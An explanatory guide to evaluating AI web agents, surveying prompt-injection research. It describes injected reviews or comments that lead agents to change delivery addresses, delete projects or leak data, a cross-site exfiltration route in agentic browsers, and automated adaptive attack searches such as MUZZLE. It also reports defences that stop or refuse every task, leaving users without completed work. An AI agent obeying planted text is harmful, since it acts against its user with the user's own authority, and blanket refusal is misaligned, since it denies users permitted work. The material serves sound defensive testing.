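# Evaluating AI Web Agents for Security, Task Success and Cost Together

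## What web agents do and what the three measures are

A web agent is a system in which a language model reads web content and takes actions on websites to complete a user's task. A user might ask it in ordinary language to reorder the printer ink she bought in March, and the agent then opens pages, types into boxes and clicks buttons until it places the order or stops without finishing. Some web agents are research prototypes. Others are built into commercial browsers or offered as browser extensions, including Gemini in Google's Chrome, the agent in Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome.

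Evaluating a web agent involves measuring whether it completes its tasks, whether an attacker can turn it against its user, and how much it costs to run. Developers and researchers often publish only one of these measures, which is easy to misread without the others.

### The loop, the page and the harness

Older web automation followed scripts in which a programmer specified in advance which button to press, and a script broke when the site moved the button. A web agent instead uses a language model to choose each action as it goes. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which the software gathers the content of the current page and sends it to the model along with the original task. The model returns an instruction, such as to click the button labelled "Continue". The software carries out the instruction, then repeats the cycle with the resulting page.

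Researchers call an agent built this way a reactive agent, or a ReAct agent, after a method that alternates reasoning with action. Each action depends on what the agent finds on the current page, so nobody can know the full sequence in advance. This dependence on page content lets the agent handle websites its developers never saw, but it also causes the agent's security problems.

A page can reach the model in several forms. Some agents take a screenshot and reply with a place to click or a key to press. Others read the page's structure, either the browser's internal tree of headings, links and buttons or the simplified version that screen readers use. An API-based agent bypasses the visible page by calling the website's programming interface, which returns structured data such as a list of orders with dates and prices. Each form can leave out information. For example, an agent that reads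 only the structure can miss words inside an image, which an agent working from screenshots will read even if an attacker put them there. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, surveyed 68 popular open-source projects and found that 67.7% give the model a text version of the page and 39.8% give it images. The figures add up to more than 100% because some projects do both.

The harness is the software around the model that shows it pages, carries out its actions and keeps its history. Wu and colleagues divide the harness's work into four stages. It first turns the user's request into a statement of the task, often using a language model. It then selects how much of the page to pass on, including hidden and off-screen text. Next it organises the planning, which may be done by one model or by several with separate roles. Finally, it converts a decision like "add the ink to the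 basket" into a click on a particular element.

These engineering details greatly affect the security results. Wu and colleagues ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in two harnesses. Excluding attacks that the agent lacked the skill to carry out, it withstood 83.79% of attacks in Agent-E and 42.89% in Skyvern 2.0. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and the exact figures matter less than the gap. We can't say how safe a model is as a web agent without naming the harness.

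### How a shop review can redirect an agent

Suppose a user is logged in to an online shop and asks her agent to read the reviews of a kettle and tell her whether the lid leaks. The agent opens the product page, where one of the twelve reviews is fake. It contains an instruction for any AI assistant reading it to open the customer's account page and change the delivery address.

The harness now combines the user's request, the steps so far and the page, including the twelfth review, into a single text input and prompts the model for the next action. The model should follow the request and use the review only as evidence about the kettle, but both are text in the same input, and nothing guarantees that the model will keep them separate. If it treats the reviewer's sentence as part of the task, its next action is to open the account page.

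This is called prompt injection, where an attacker places instructions in content the agent will read so that the agent acts for the attacker. Many writers call it indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the agent. The planted text may make the agent do something the user never asked for, as here, or it may leave the task unchanged but distort the answer, for instance by making the agent recommend the attacker's kettle to her.

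On this task, the agent cannot decline to read what strangers write, because the task depends on that content. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* and attribute the flaw to timing. A reactive agent shows the model untrusted content while the model is deciding what to do. Changing the form of the page does not fix this, since a review returned by a programming interface was still written by a stranger. In their tests, attacks succeeded 25.5% of the time against a reactive agent that used only the browser and 16.2% of the time against one that could also call the sites' interfaces.

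The example is dangerous because the user is logged in. When she signs in, the shop gives her browser a token and treats every later request that carries the token as hers. An agent working in her browser sends the same token, so the shop treats the change of address as hers too. Security researchers call such an agent a "confused deputy", meaning a program that someone tricks into using authority they don't have themselves. The attacker only needs permission to post a review and doesn't have to know a password or break into anything.

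How much an attacker can gain depends on where the agent runs. Shapira and colleagues point out that an agent installed as a browser extension inherits the user's open sessions, whereas one that launches a fresh browser starts logged out, and one in a remote sandbox normally has neither her sessions nor her files. The last two setups protect her less once she logs the agent in, which she will have to do sooner or later because reordering ink requires an account.

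### What researchers found in deployed browsers

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tested how far this reach extends in seven browsers with built-in agents that anyone could install. All seven let the agent read pages as a signed-in user sees them. Their paper, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, focuses mainly on the browser rule that stops one website from reading another's pages, even when one page is embedded in the other. This rule is why a person can keep her bank open in one tab and a dubious site in the next.

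In four of the seven, the agent could read across that boundary. An attacker can exploit this in a few steps. The user visits the attacker's page, which embeds a page from another site, and asks the agent for a summary. Text planted on the attacker's page leads the agent to include the embedded content in the summary and enter the summary into a form, which is then automatically submitted to the attacker.

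Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the full theft only on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. For Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, they established only that there would be something to steal if an injection succeeded. The attack also requires a sensitive site that allows other sites to embed it and has lax cookie settings, and many such sites will not meet these conditions. OpenAI has also retired Atlas, which no longer receives updates, according to the help page *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*. The study therefore does not measure how often real users are harmed. It does establish that in several products a thirty-year-old protection had come to depend on whether a language model could be tricked. In a June news release from the University of Washington, Kohlbrenner said that "browser agents aren't ready for the public."

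Planted instructions are already on the open web, but they are rare. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) checked 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in every hundred thousand. Many had aims other than theft, such as improving someone's reputation, detecting AI crawlers or keeping them away from content. The low rate is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker would choose pages that agents visit while logged in.

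### Three measures and three imagined agents

Task success, the simplest of the three measures, is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly. Many papers call it utility. Testers measure it by giving the agent a few hundred tasks with known correct outcomes. To measure attack success, they plant attacks in pages the agent will read during such tasks and count the share that succeed. An attack may count as successful once the agent starts pursuing the attacker's goal, or only if the agent achieves it. Cost includes the money spent on each task, mainly to run the model, and the time the user waits.

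Each measure, used alone, can put the wrong agent on top. Imagine three agents, with invented figures:

| Imagined agent | Task success | Attack success | Cost per errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | almost nothing |
| Obeys everything | 80% | 80% | $0.10 |
| Safe and capable, but expensive | 80% | 0% | $2.00 |

A test of security alone gives the first agent a perfect score because no attack has ever succeeded against it, even though no user has ever completed a task with it. Real products do not go that far, but the least risky browser in the Washington study, Firefox AI Mode, could also do the least.

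Like an agent that refuses, an agent that lacks the skill to carry out an attack can get undeserved credit for security. For example, an agent that cannot find the account page will never change the delivery address, even if it would follow an attacker's instruction to do so. Wu and colleagues therefore paired every attack with a harmless version that asked the agent directly to perform the same kind of interaction. When an agent completed neither, they recorded a capability failure and gave it no credit for security. They found that more capable agents were not always more secure. Skyvern 2.0, the most capable of the six open-source harnesses they tested, could handle 85.25% of the cases but withstood only 58.01% of the attacks within its abilities. Agent-E could handle just 61.33% of the cases but withstood 79.76% of the attacks within its abilities.

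The second agent follows every instruction it reads. On clean websites this does no harm and may even help, since legitimate pages also contain many instructions, such as "choose a size" before adding shoes to the basket. A test of task success alone therefore cannot distinguish this agent from the third. Its attack success rate is no higher than 80% only because it fails at the attacker's tasks about as often as it fails at the user's.

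Apart from its price, the third agent looks like the best choice. At thirty errands a day, it costs $60, while the obedient agent costs $3. Some users would pay that for an agent with access to a company's accounts. Most would not pay it to buy a kettle, and a defence doesn't protect people who switch it off. The factor of twenty is made up, but safety does have drawbacks in practice. Chow and colleagues built an agent called Baya, which writes its whole program before it looks at the live site, so that planted text cannot add new steps. No attack in their tests succeeded against it, and it completed more tasks than the reactive agents. However, it took an average of 327 seconds per task, compared with 60 for the reactive agent that used only the browser.

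None of the imagined agents beats another on all three measures, so the measurements show buyers what they would give up with each choice, but not which agent to choose. For the comparison to be valid, all three figures have to come from the same agent with the same settings. A developer who tests security with every safeguard on and task success with the safeguards off has measured two different agents, and may well publish the best number from each.

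Recent figures on deployed products show how much is left out when attack success is reported alone. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, reports results on attacks supplied by professional testers. Of the attacks that reached the model, 17.6% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the newer Opus 5, before any further safeguards. Anthropic then added detectors that screen web content and a classifier that blocks actions that do not match the user's request. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

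These are strong results, though they come from the company that sells the product. A classifier that blocks bad actions will presumably block some good ones too, but Anthropic gives no task success rate or cost beside the attack rates, so a reader cannot tell how the protection affects either. It also matters how many attacks "reached the model". Fewer reached Opus 4.5 because the way it carried out its tasks led it to encounter the planted text less often. Counting the runs where a model never saw that text as successful defences would make the weaker model look safer than it is.

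Outside testers reported higher prompt injection success rates than Anthropic did. Wu and colleagues measured 16.67% for Claude Computer Use and 14.29% for Gemini Computer Use, two commercial agents. They used different attacks and a smaller, older Claude model, so their figures do not contradict Anthropic's. There is little comparable data for other products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no documented safety results or third-party testing for Perplexity's Comet, one of the most autonomous agents on the market.

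In a joint evaluation, the testers first choose the attacks, then an environment of websites and tasks in which to plant them. They set up their own copies of the sites, which they can reset between runs, and make sure the grading treats browser agents and API-based agents alike. They then run each agent with the attacks in place, score both the user's task and the attack in the same run, and record its cost. Finally, they compare the agents on security, task success and cost together.

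## Choosing which attacks to test

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing who the attacker was. An agent may withstand attacks from someone who can only post a product review but not from someone who runs the shop, who has far more power. Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a short statement of who the attacker is, what they control, what they know about the agent and what counts as harm.

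### Writing the threat model

The attacker in the kettle example was a reviewer. Other people can also influence what the agent sees or does in that shop:

| Attacker | What they control | What they might want |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer or commenter | The text of a review and its star rating | A new delivery address on the user's account |
| Third-party seller | The product's title, description and pictures | A sale that should have gone to a better kettle |
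| Advertiser | An advert or widget inside the page | The user's personal details |
| Site owner | Everything on the site, including its layout | The user's card number |
| The user | The request itself | Help in harming somebody else |

Researchers who build defences usually trust the site owner. Chow and colleagues treat the shop and the company that supplies the model as honest, and everything written by customers, sellers and advertisers as hostile. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also trust the site owner in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*. They argue that a malicious site can do harm just by loading, and that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, most of them run by established organisations. Trusting the owner is reasonable for an agent that reorders ink from a familiar shop, but not for one that follows a search result to an unfamiliar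 shop.

Attack success rates depend heavily on what the attacker can do. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built StakeBench, a shopping benchmark in which attackers can write only reviews, ratings and the product details that sellers supply. They cannot add pop-ups, rearrange the page or change the agent's own instructions. The team argues that tests granting those powers measure a danger that no real reviewer poses. For comparison, the team placed hostile text directly in the user's request, and attacks succeeded in 77% to 92% of runs, depending on the agent, compared with 42% to 69% when the text was on the page.

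Attackers also differ in what they know. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between attackers who have the model's weights, those who can see the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, and those who see only its output. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who runs their own copy of the agent and records the traffic between it and its model, then attacks other people's agents using only an ordinary account on the site. This is a sensible default, since anyone can install an open-source agent or a commercial browser and practise on it.

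The last part of the threat model is harm. Security researchers usually sort harms into leaking private information (confidentiality), taking unwanted actions (integrity) and preventing the task from finishing (availability). *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey by Wang, Li and colleagues, found that 30 of 37 attack papers concerned integrity and only two concerned availability. None of the 41 defence papers it covered protected availability, although a malicious review that traps an agent in a loop will run up the user's bill.

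The tester should define each harm as something she can check, such as a changed address in the shop's database. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) also requires that the planted text influenced the run. Otherwise, a harm the agent caused by its own mistake would count as a successful attack.

### What the attack changes

A planted review can have two effects, known as control-flow hijacking and outcome manipulation. Control-flow hijacking adds actions the task never called for, like opening the account page. Outcome manipulation leaves the task as it is but corrupts the result, such as which kettle the agent buys. Chow and colleagues compare hijacking to running arbitrary code on someone's computer, and outcome manipulation to tampering with the data a legitimate program reads. To tell them apart, a tester can ask whether the planted text added a step or only changed a value or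 choice within the steps already allowed.

A defence can stop hijacking and do nothing about outcome manipulation. Suppose a user asks for the best-reviewed kettle under $50, and her agent fixes its whole plan before opening the shop's website: search, read the reviews, pick a kettle, buy it. A planted review cannot add a visit to the account page because the plan contains no such step. But it may still cause the model that reads the reviews to pick the wrong kettle, which the agent will then buy while following its plan. Chow and colleagues' agent Baya works much like this, and they exclude outcome manipulation from its security guarantees, so its 0% attack success rate applies only to hijacking.

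An experiment in Wang and colleagues' survey shows the same split. It tested eight defences on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Two of them, Progent and Melon, cut attacks that made the agent call an unauthorised tool almost to zero. Neither helped much against attacks that changed a tool's inputs, such as the account number for a payment, or that invented a fact to make the agent follow the wrong branch of an "if" instruction. These defences check whether the agent is allowed to make a payment, which it is, but not how it chose the payee.

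Testers should keep two further kinds of attack separate from both of these. The first, usually called a jailbreak, is a user's own request for something harmful, which puts other people at risk. An agent can be good at refusing such requests and still obey instructions in a stranger's review, so a combined success rate hides how well it resists each attack. The second is deceptive page design. The page contains no instructions to an AI, so a filter that looks for injected commands won't catch it. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested lures such as fake identity checks and prize draws, which succeeded 67.5% of the time on average.

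### Who pays for a successful attack

A review that steers an agent towards one kettle may still leave the user with a good kettle, but the sellers of other kettles lose a sale and the shop's rankings become a little less useful. Wang and colleagues built StakeBench around this observation. They argue that users, sellers and platforms each decide separately what to protect, and that none of them can judge their own exposure from a single success rate.

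The benchmark runs on a working copy of an online shop and covers twelve kinds of harm. Four affect users, including leaked payment details and unwanted purchases. Four affect sellers, including distorted reviews and malicious cancellations. The other four affect the platform, such as when an agent obeys a fake notice from the shop or gets stuck in a loop. Wang and colleagues wrote 22 attack templates, 13 for planting on pages and nine for the user's request, and filled each in for twelve product categories, which gave 264 cases. They tested two agents, NanoBrowser and Browser Use, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran every case three times with each pairing, for 3,168 runs in total.

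For the attacks planted on pages, the results by victim were:

| Who is harmed | Attack success, NanoBrowser / Browser Use | User's task disrupted, NanoBrowser / Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| User | 49.5% / 50.5% | 18.5% / 18.8% |
| Seller | 60.0% / 56.7% | 35.0% / 38.7% |
| Platform | 48.2% / 46.1% | 34.6% / 35.4% |

Attacks on sellers succeeded most often and did the most damage to the user's task. Attacks on users succeeded about half the time but disrupted fewer than a fifth of the tasks. In at least three runs out of ten, then, the attack succeeded and the agent still completed the user's task, so a user who checked only that the task was done would not notice the attack.

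Wang and colleagues' finding that platforms are harmed in nearly every successful attack follows largely from how they labelled the attacks. They marked every template aimed at a user or seller as also harming the platform, because leaking an address, for example, also breaks the shop's rules. Among the platform harms, only the loop attacks had their own templates. The platform row also averages the rates for four kinds of harm, so it does not give the share of runs in which the platform was harmed.

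Another of their experiments used the same template for unwanted purchases but varied how closely the attacker's goal resembled the user's. When the attacker's product came from the same category as the one the user wanted, the attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs on Browser Use and 79.2% on NanoBrowser. With a product from another category, the rates fell to 30.6% and 27.8%. When the goal was not a purchase, the rate fell to 5.6% on Browser Use but stayed at 27.8% on NanoBrowser. A tester who plants only dramatic goals, such as deleting an account, will probably underestimate how easily an agent can be steered to a product similar to the one the user wanted.

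These high rates are open to objection because some task prompts gave the agent latitude, such as permission to buy a substitute if the reviews recommended one. An agent that then buys what a planted review recommends has done something close to what the user asked. Wang and colleagues defend the wording as how people really delegate, and they settled on it by running the tasks on clean pages, without looking at attack results. That is fair, but reporting tasks with and without such permission separately would help. StakeBench also covers just one shop and no defences. Its argument about victims doesn't depend on these points, and testers can apply it to their own attacks by recording who loses in each.

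### Fixed templates and adaptive attacks

The cheapest way to test is to write a set of attacks once and use the same text on every agent, which also lets other researchers repeat the test. Fixed attacks still find weaknesses. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran 169 of them against a general-purpose agent with access to email, chat, files and the web. Between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded, depending on which of five recent models the agent used. Instructions that a stranger posted in a group chat worked every time on all five models.

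Fixed attacks become outdated. Nikolić and colleagues found that the original attacks in WASP, an earlier hand-written set for web agents, no longer succeeded against recent models, and had to strengthen them before comparing defences. By then, a score of zero on the original set showed only that an agent could resist those particular attacks.

In 14 of the 37 attack papers in Wang and colleagues' survey, researchers used software to search for effective wording. People who build defences still mostly test them against hand-written templates, which Wang and colleagues say gives a "false sense of security".

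The survey also criticises the benchmarks' tasks. In all five benchmarks it examined, the tasks are static, meaning that the user's request alone determines what the agent should do. Real requests often depend on what the agent reads along the way. A user may ask an agent to set up a program by following its manual, or to cancel an order if the seller reports a delay. A defence that makes the agent ignore whatever it reads does well on static tasks and fails on these context-dependent ones, but the benchmarks don't measure that failure. The survey found that 34 of the 41 defences could not handle context-dependent tasks without a person's help.

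In the team's own tests, which included such tasks, Progent brought task success below 30%, although it had nearly eliminated unauthorised tool calls. It also finished in less time than the undefended agent, mainly because it refused early. Judged on security and speed alone, it would have looked like an excellent defence.

The criticism applies to web agents too. Chow and colleagues measured Baya's task success on WebArena, a collection of test websites. They cite an analysis that found no WebArena task whose steps had to come from the content of a page. Baya cannot do such tasks by design. It did well on the tasks tested, but its score does not reflect that limitation.

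An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular agent and defence under test. Nasr and colleagues argue that only such attacks can support a claim of robustness, because real attackers can see the defence before choosing an attack. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They generated a batch of attacks, scored each one, used the best to write the next batch, and repeated the process. They did this with several kinds of search algorithm, and also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

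Two of the defences were Spotlighting, which puts special markers in the model's input to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on the user's task. Attack success rates were as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks, but exceeded 95% for both defences with an automated search. Human contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

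These figures have limits. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much that would cost. They also tested different defences on different benchmarks, so their rates can't be used to rank the defences. Finally, they did not test browser agents, where an attacker must also find a place on a site that the agent will read.

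### How MUZZLE searches for attacks

Syros and colleagues also automated that part. Their program, MUZZLE, first runs the agent on an ordinary task, such as replying to problem reports on a code-hosting site, and records which parts of each page the agent reads. It ranks these parts by how visible they are to the agent, how much text they hold and whether an ordinary user could write there. It also gives the agent the attacker's goal as a direct request, to learn which steps the site requires.

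Next, MUZZLE puts a harmless placeholder in the most promising spot and repeats the task to see where the placeholder appears in the model's input. A language model then drafts text for that position and revises it until the target model's next step departs from the user's task. Finally, MUZZLE runs the entire task with the text in place. If the agent saw the text but ignored it, MUZZLE tries new wording, or another spot if the agent never saw the text.

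Syros and colleagues report 44 attacks, one for each successful search out of 100. They ran five searches for each combination of agent, task and goal, so several of the 44 share a site and a goal. Replies and comments were the best places to plant text, because new forum posts dropped out of view before the agent arrived. In a few cases, text on one site led the agent to log in to a different site and destroy data there, which a tester who examines one site at a time would miss.

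They then replayed attacks ten times on each of three sites. MUZZLE's attacks reached the attacker's goal in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for a fixed WASP template. The comparison is somewhat biased towards MUZZLE, because they chose goals for which it had already found a working attack. The agents also had no dedicated defences and used models that are now old, including GPT-4o, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The method is still practical. One typical successful search took about fifteen minutes, more than a third of which was spent starting up and resetting the test sites.

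Adaptive attacks make it harder to compare agents, because each agent faces different attack text. One solution is to run a fixed set of attacks on every agent, then allow the same number of search attempts against each agent with its defences switched on, and report both attack success rates. If the number of attempts differs, the agent that testers attacked least will look safest.

### When the planner never sees the text

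Some designers of defences argue, reasonably, that better wording can't change an agent's actions if untrusted text never reaches the model that chooses them. Baya is one such design. Another, by Nikolić and colleagues, puts a labelled blank over every part of the page that strangers wrote. When the agent needs something from behind a blank, a second model reads the text and may answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. The designers already assume that an attacker completely controls these answers, so searching for more persuasive wording would only confirm that assumption.

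The reply is right about control-flow hijacking, provided the software works as described. It also means that an attack success rate of zero is weak evidence for such a defence. When Chow and colleagues ran their agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, no attack succeeded against Baya or the two undefended reactive agents. The attacks could not distinguish the three, so the case for Baya in that setting rests on its design. A useful test would target the assumptions behind that design, three of which seem especially worth checking.

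**Mislabelled content.** Masking protects the agent only if someone has correctly marked which parts of the page strangers can write. Nikolić and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the description containing the attacks as trusted. Attack success rose from 0% to 6%, compared with 17% for an undefended agent, though the margins of error were wide. The true risk may be higher, because they had tuned their attacks on the undefended agent and not on one with a mislabelled element. When hostile text is labelled as trusted, the planner reads it and its wording matters again, so an adaptive search would be worthwhile here.

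Such mistakes will happen. When a language model did the labelling, it missed none of the untrusted kinds of element on Reddit. On GitLab, the kinds it missed made up 8.5% of those that either the model or a person had marked as untrusted.

**Error messages.** When one of Baya's programs fails, the planning model receives the error and may try again up to three times. Chow and colleagues require that these messages contain no text written by strangers, and their threat model excludes any site operation that breaks this rule. But websites often repeat a rejected value in the error, such as the name of a product they could not find. To check for such leaks without writing an attack, a tester can put a unique, harmless string in each field that strangers control, trigger as many kinds of failure as possible, and search everything the planning model received for those strings.

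An agent following a correct plan still uses values from the page. In 11 of 627 programs, Baya passed site content to a model while the program was running, for tasks such as classifying reviews. That model cannot take actions, but its answer may determine which product the agent buys. To test this, the tester can skip writing the attack text, replace the model's answer with the worst one the program would accept, and see what happens.

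Nikolić and colleagues did something similar on GitLab by having a model play an attacker who controlled every answer the agent received about masked content. Most of the resulting harm was failed or abandoned tasks, but two cases were more serious. In one, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a particular project. The agent asks whether each masked project name is the right one, gets a false yes, and invites the colleague to the attacker's project. In the other, the agent gives a stranger with a similar username access to the user's project. Both cases involve only actions that the task allows, so they are outcome manipulation, which the masks were not meant to prevent.

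Their system can also return free text if the user approves it first, which assumes that users will reject hostile text. A test of this assumption would show users both honest and hostile extracts and count how many hostile ones they approve. The other checks need a site where the tester can write in any field, force errors and change the labels, so they can't be run on someone else's live shop.

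## Choosing an evaluation environment

An evaluation environment consists of the websites or tools an agent works with, the tasks it has to do, and the code that checks the results. The threat model rules out some environments. A tester worried about fake reviews needs a shop with reviews, and one worried about stolen files has to give the agent a computer with files on it. Many of the environments researchers use for web agents are based on WebArena, and several run on its sites.

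### WebArena, the common base

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, wanted websites that behave like real ones but stay the same from one test to the next. Live sites change their content without notice and use CAPTCHAs to keep bots out, so two agents tested a month apart may face different tests. The team sorted about 200 examples from their own browsing histories into categories, picked the four most prominent, and built a site for each from open-source software. They added a map, a calculator, a scratchpad, an offline copy of English Wikipedia and some user manuals. The 812 tasks fall mainly on five sites:

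| Site | What it contains | Whose account the agent uses | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | About 90,000 products with prices, pictures and reviews | A customer with more than 35 orders over two years | 187 |
| Shop administration | Sample data for an online store | The owner, who can read and change everything | 182 |
| GitLab | 300 code repositories and over 1,000 contributors | A developer who maintains several popular projects and some private ones | 180 |
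| Forum | 95 boards and 127,390 posts | A user with many posts and comments | 106 |
| Map | The north-eastern United States | None | 109 |
| Two sites together | | | 48 |

*Beyond Browsing* (2024), a study of API-based agents, reports all the task counts except the one for shop administration, which is the total of 812 minus the other counts.

The accounts are important for security testing because a stored cookie logs the agent in before it starts, as in the kettle example. An attacker who plants text could then misuse the agent's access to an order history or private projects, or its power to delete a store's products. Zhou and colleagues added the accounts for realism, without considering attackers.

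WebArena's tasks come from 241 templates with blanks to fill in, with about three tasks per template. In some tasks, the agent has to look up information, such as when the user last bought shampoo. In others, it has to find a page or change something, for example by posting a question on the right board of the forum. To grade a run, the software compares the agent's answer with a reference answer or inspects the site afterwards. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) used version 1.2.3 of WebArena Verified, a curated edition of the tasks with deterministic checks.

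A few tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not list, and the correct response is "N/A". The published scores imply 36 such tasks, so the imagined agent that refuses everything would score about 4% rather than zero if it answered "N/A" each time. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of tasks, and half of their failures were slips such as misreading the request or leaving out part of the answer. The best agent in 2023 scored 14.41%, but that is a poor guide to how today's agents perform.

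WebArena measures task success and nothing else. For a security tester, its value lies in the many places where strangers can write.

### Putting attackers on WebArena's sites

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, planted injections in the copies of the GitLab and forum sites that come with VisualWebArena, an extension of WebArena that adds tasks involving images. They criticized earlier tests for often giving the attacker control of the whole page. An attacker who controls the form fields on a checkout page does not need to trick an agent, because the form already collects the card number.

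The attacker in WASP has an ordinary account. He can open an issue on GitLab (a problem report attached to a project), write a forum post, or comment on either. He cannot change the layout, create pop-ups or edit what other people wrote, and he knows nothing about the agent's inner workings. In the main tests, the planted text mentions the user's request, which a real attacker would have to guess. Evtimov and colleagues also wrote a version that doesn't rely on knowing the request, and it diverted agents less often.

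The team built the cases by pairing attacker goals with user goals. There are 12 attacker goals on GitLab, such as deleting the user's project or making the attacker its owner, and nine on the forum, such as changing the email address on the user's account. The team checked that each is achievable. Each site also has two deliberately easy user goals, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue. Pairing every attacker goal with both user goals on its site gives 42 combinations. The team planted each combination in two ways, once with the instruction in the visible text and once with it inside a link's address, which makes 84 cases. The agent first visits the page that holds the planted text, so it cannot avoid the attack by failing to find the page.

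The 84 cases contain only four different user tasks. That is enough to show when an agent abandons its work under attack, but it is weak evidence of how useful the agent is. The number of attacks is also small. If an agent withstands all 84, its true attack success rate could still be as high as 3.5%, because an agent with that rate would withstand them all by chance one time in twenty. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats the cases as independent when they share goals and wording. Nikolić and colleagues found that recent models resist WASP's original text, so a tester should treat the 84 cases as a starting set.

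WASP comes with its own user tasks. In *DoomArena*, Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025) present software that adds attacks to existing tasks, which they describe as "not a benchmark in itself". The tester writes a short configuration specifying which component is hostile (such as an advert or a product catalogue), which attack to use from a library, and what counts as success. Code called a gateway sits between the environment and the agent, and inserts the hostile content into each page before the agent receives it. The team wrote one gateway for BrowserGym, which gives web agents a common interface to eight benchmarks including WebArena, and another for τ-bench, where agents serve airline and shop customers by calling tools.

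DoomArena keeps the original tasks and checks in place, so a tester can run the same WebArena task with the gateway on and off and measure attack success, as well as task success with and without the attack. It also reports how often the attack and the user's task both succeed, which it calls the stealth rate.

Measuring task completion on attacked pages can expose failures that the attack success rate and task completion on clean pages both miss. Boisvert and colleagues planted hostile adverts on WebArena's forum, and the attacks succeeded in 80.7% of tasks against an agent using GPT-4o. They then added a second model that stopped the task when it detected an attack, and attack success fell to zero. Task completion fell slightly on clean pages, from 21.2% to 18.6%. On attacked pages it fell from 11.4% to zero because the second model stopped every task, so anyone could disable the agent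 by buying an advert.

An attack's success rate on one site does not reliably predict its rate on another. In the same experiments, the adverts succeeded in 48.2% to 80.7% of forum tasks, depending on the model, but in 25.0% to 40.6% of shop tasks.

Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) object in *RedTeamCUA* that DoomArena gives the attacker unrealistic control over the page. Boisvert and colleagues answer that an attacker can buy the advertising space. That is plausible for a site that sells such space and lets buyers supply their own code, but not for a GitLab project page. The objection applies more to the attacks they ran than to the software, since DoomArena's BrowserGym gateway can also poison product reviews. A bigger problem for a joint evaluation is that the gateway changes what the browser passes to the agent but not the site itself, so an API-based agent, which fetches its data directly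 from the site, would never encounter the attack.

*SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025) was designed for breadth. It tests six kinds of attack on six sites adapted from WebArena and VisualWebArena: the shop, shop administration, GitLab, the forum, Wikipedia and a classified-ads site. Two kinds of attack come from the user (jailbreaks and hostile clauses added to a normal request), and four come from the page (pop-ups, fake adverts, visual distractions and indirect prompt injection). In these four, the attacker controls the page's structure, styling and content, and so is the site owner in the threat model.

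SecureWebArena's main addition is scoring each run at three points. A language model judges whether the agent's initial reasoning goes along with the attack, human experts judge whether its actions were unsafe, and the site's records show whether the attacker got what he wanted. A developer can see from these scores where the agent went wrong, but a tester who repeats the evaluation has to find experts to read the runs. The scores cover only the attack, not whether the agent completed the user's task.

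Of the 330 tasks, 180 are jailbreaks, because the team used six jailbreak methods and only one method for each other attack. Only 30 tasks test indirect prompt injection, five on each site. By the same calculation as before, an agent that withstood all 30 could still have a true attack success rate of 9.5%. Success rates also differ so much between kinds of attack that an overall average means little. With GPT-5, pop-ups succeeded 96.67% of the time and indirect injection 36.67%.

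### Tools, desktops and a hosted service

*AgentDojo* (2024) is the best-known test of prompt injection for agents that call tools. The agent uses functions to read and send email, manage a calendar and files, pay bills, book travel or post Slack messages for a user. Attacks are placed in the data these functions return, such as the body of an email. The original release had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal from the same area.

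AgentDojo has since grown to 949 cases in version 1.2.1, according to *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on a defence. Of these, 560 cover email, calendar and file tasks, 144 cover banking, 140 cover travel and 105 cover Slack. The added cases come from new attacker goals, and the number of user tasks has stayed the same. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, an edition for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, also includes tasks in which the agent can use a computer's command line. That edition omits the example defences, and testers cannot select an older version of the tasks.

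These differences affect the results. The project's own leaderboard gives GPT-4o an attack success rate of 47.69%, while Inspect Evals reports 31.4% for the same model and an attack of the same name. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two figures are close, at 7.31% and 8.5%. A reader comparing one agent's leaderboard score with another's Inspect score could easily attribute a gap to a defence when it came from the software, so a report should give the environment's edition and version as well as its name.

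AgentDojo has two features that a joint evaluation needs. It runs the same user tasks with and without attacks, so the two task success rates can be compared. It also gives the agent each attacker goal as a direct request, which identifies the goals it is not capable of completing, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes.

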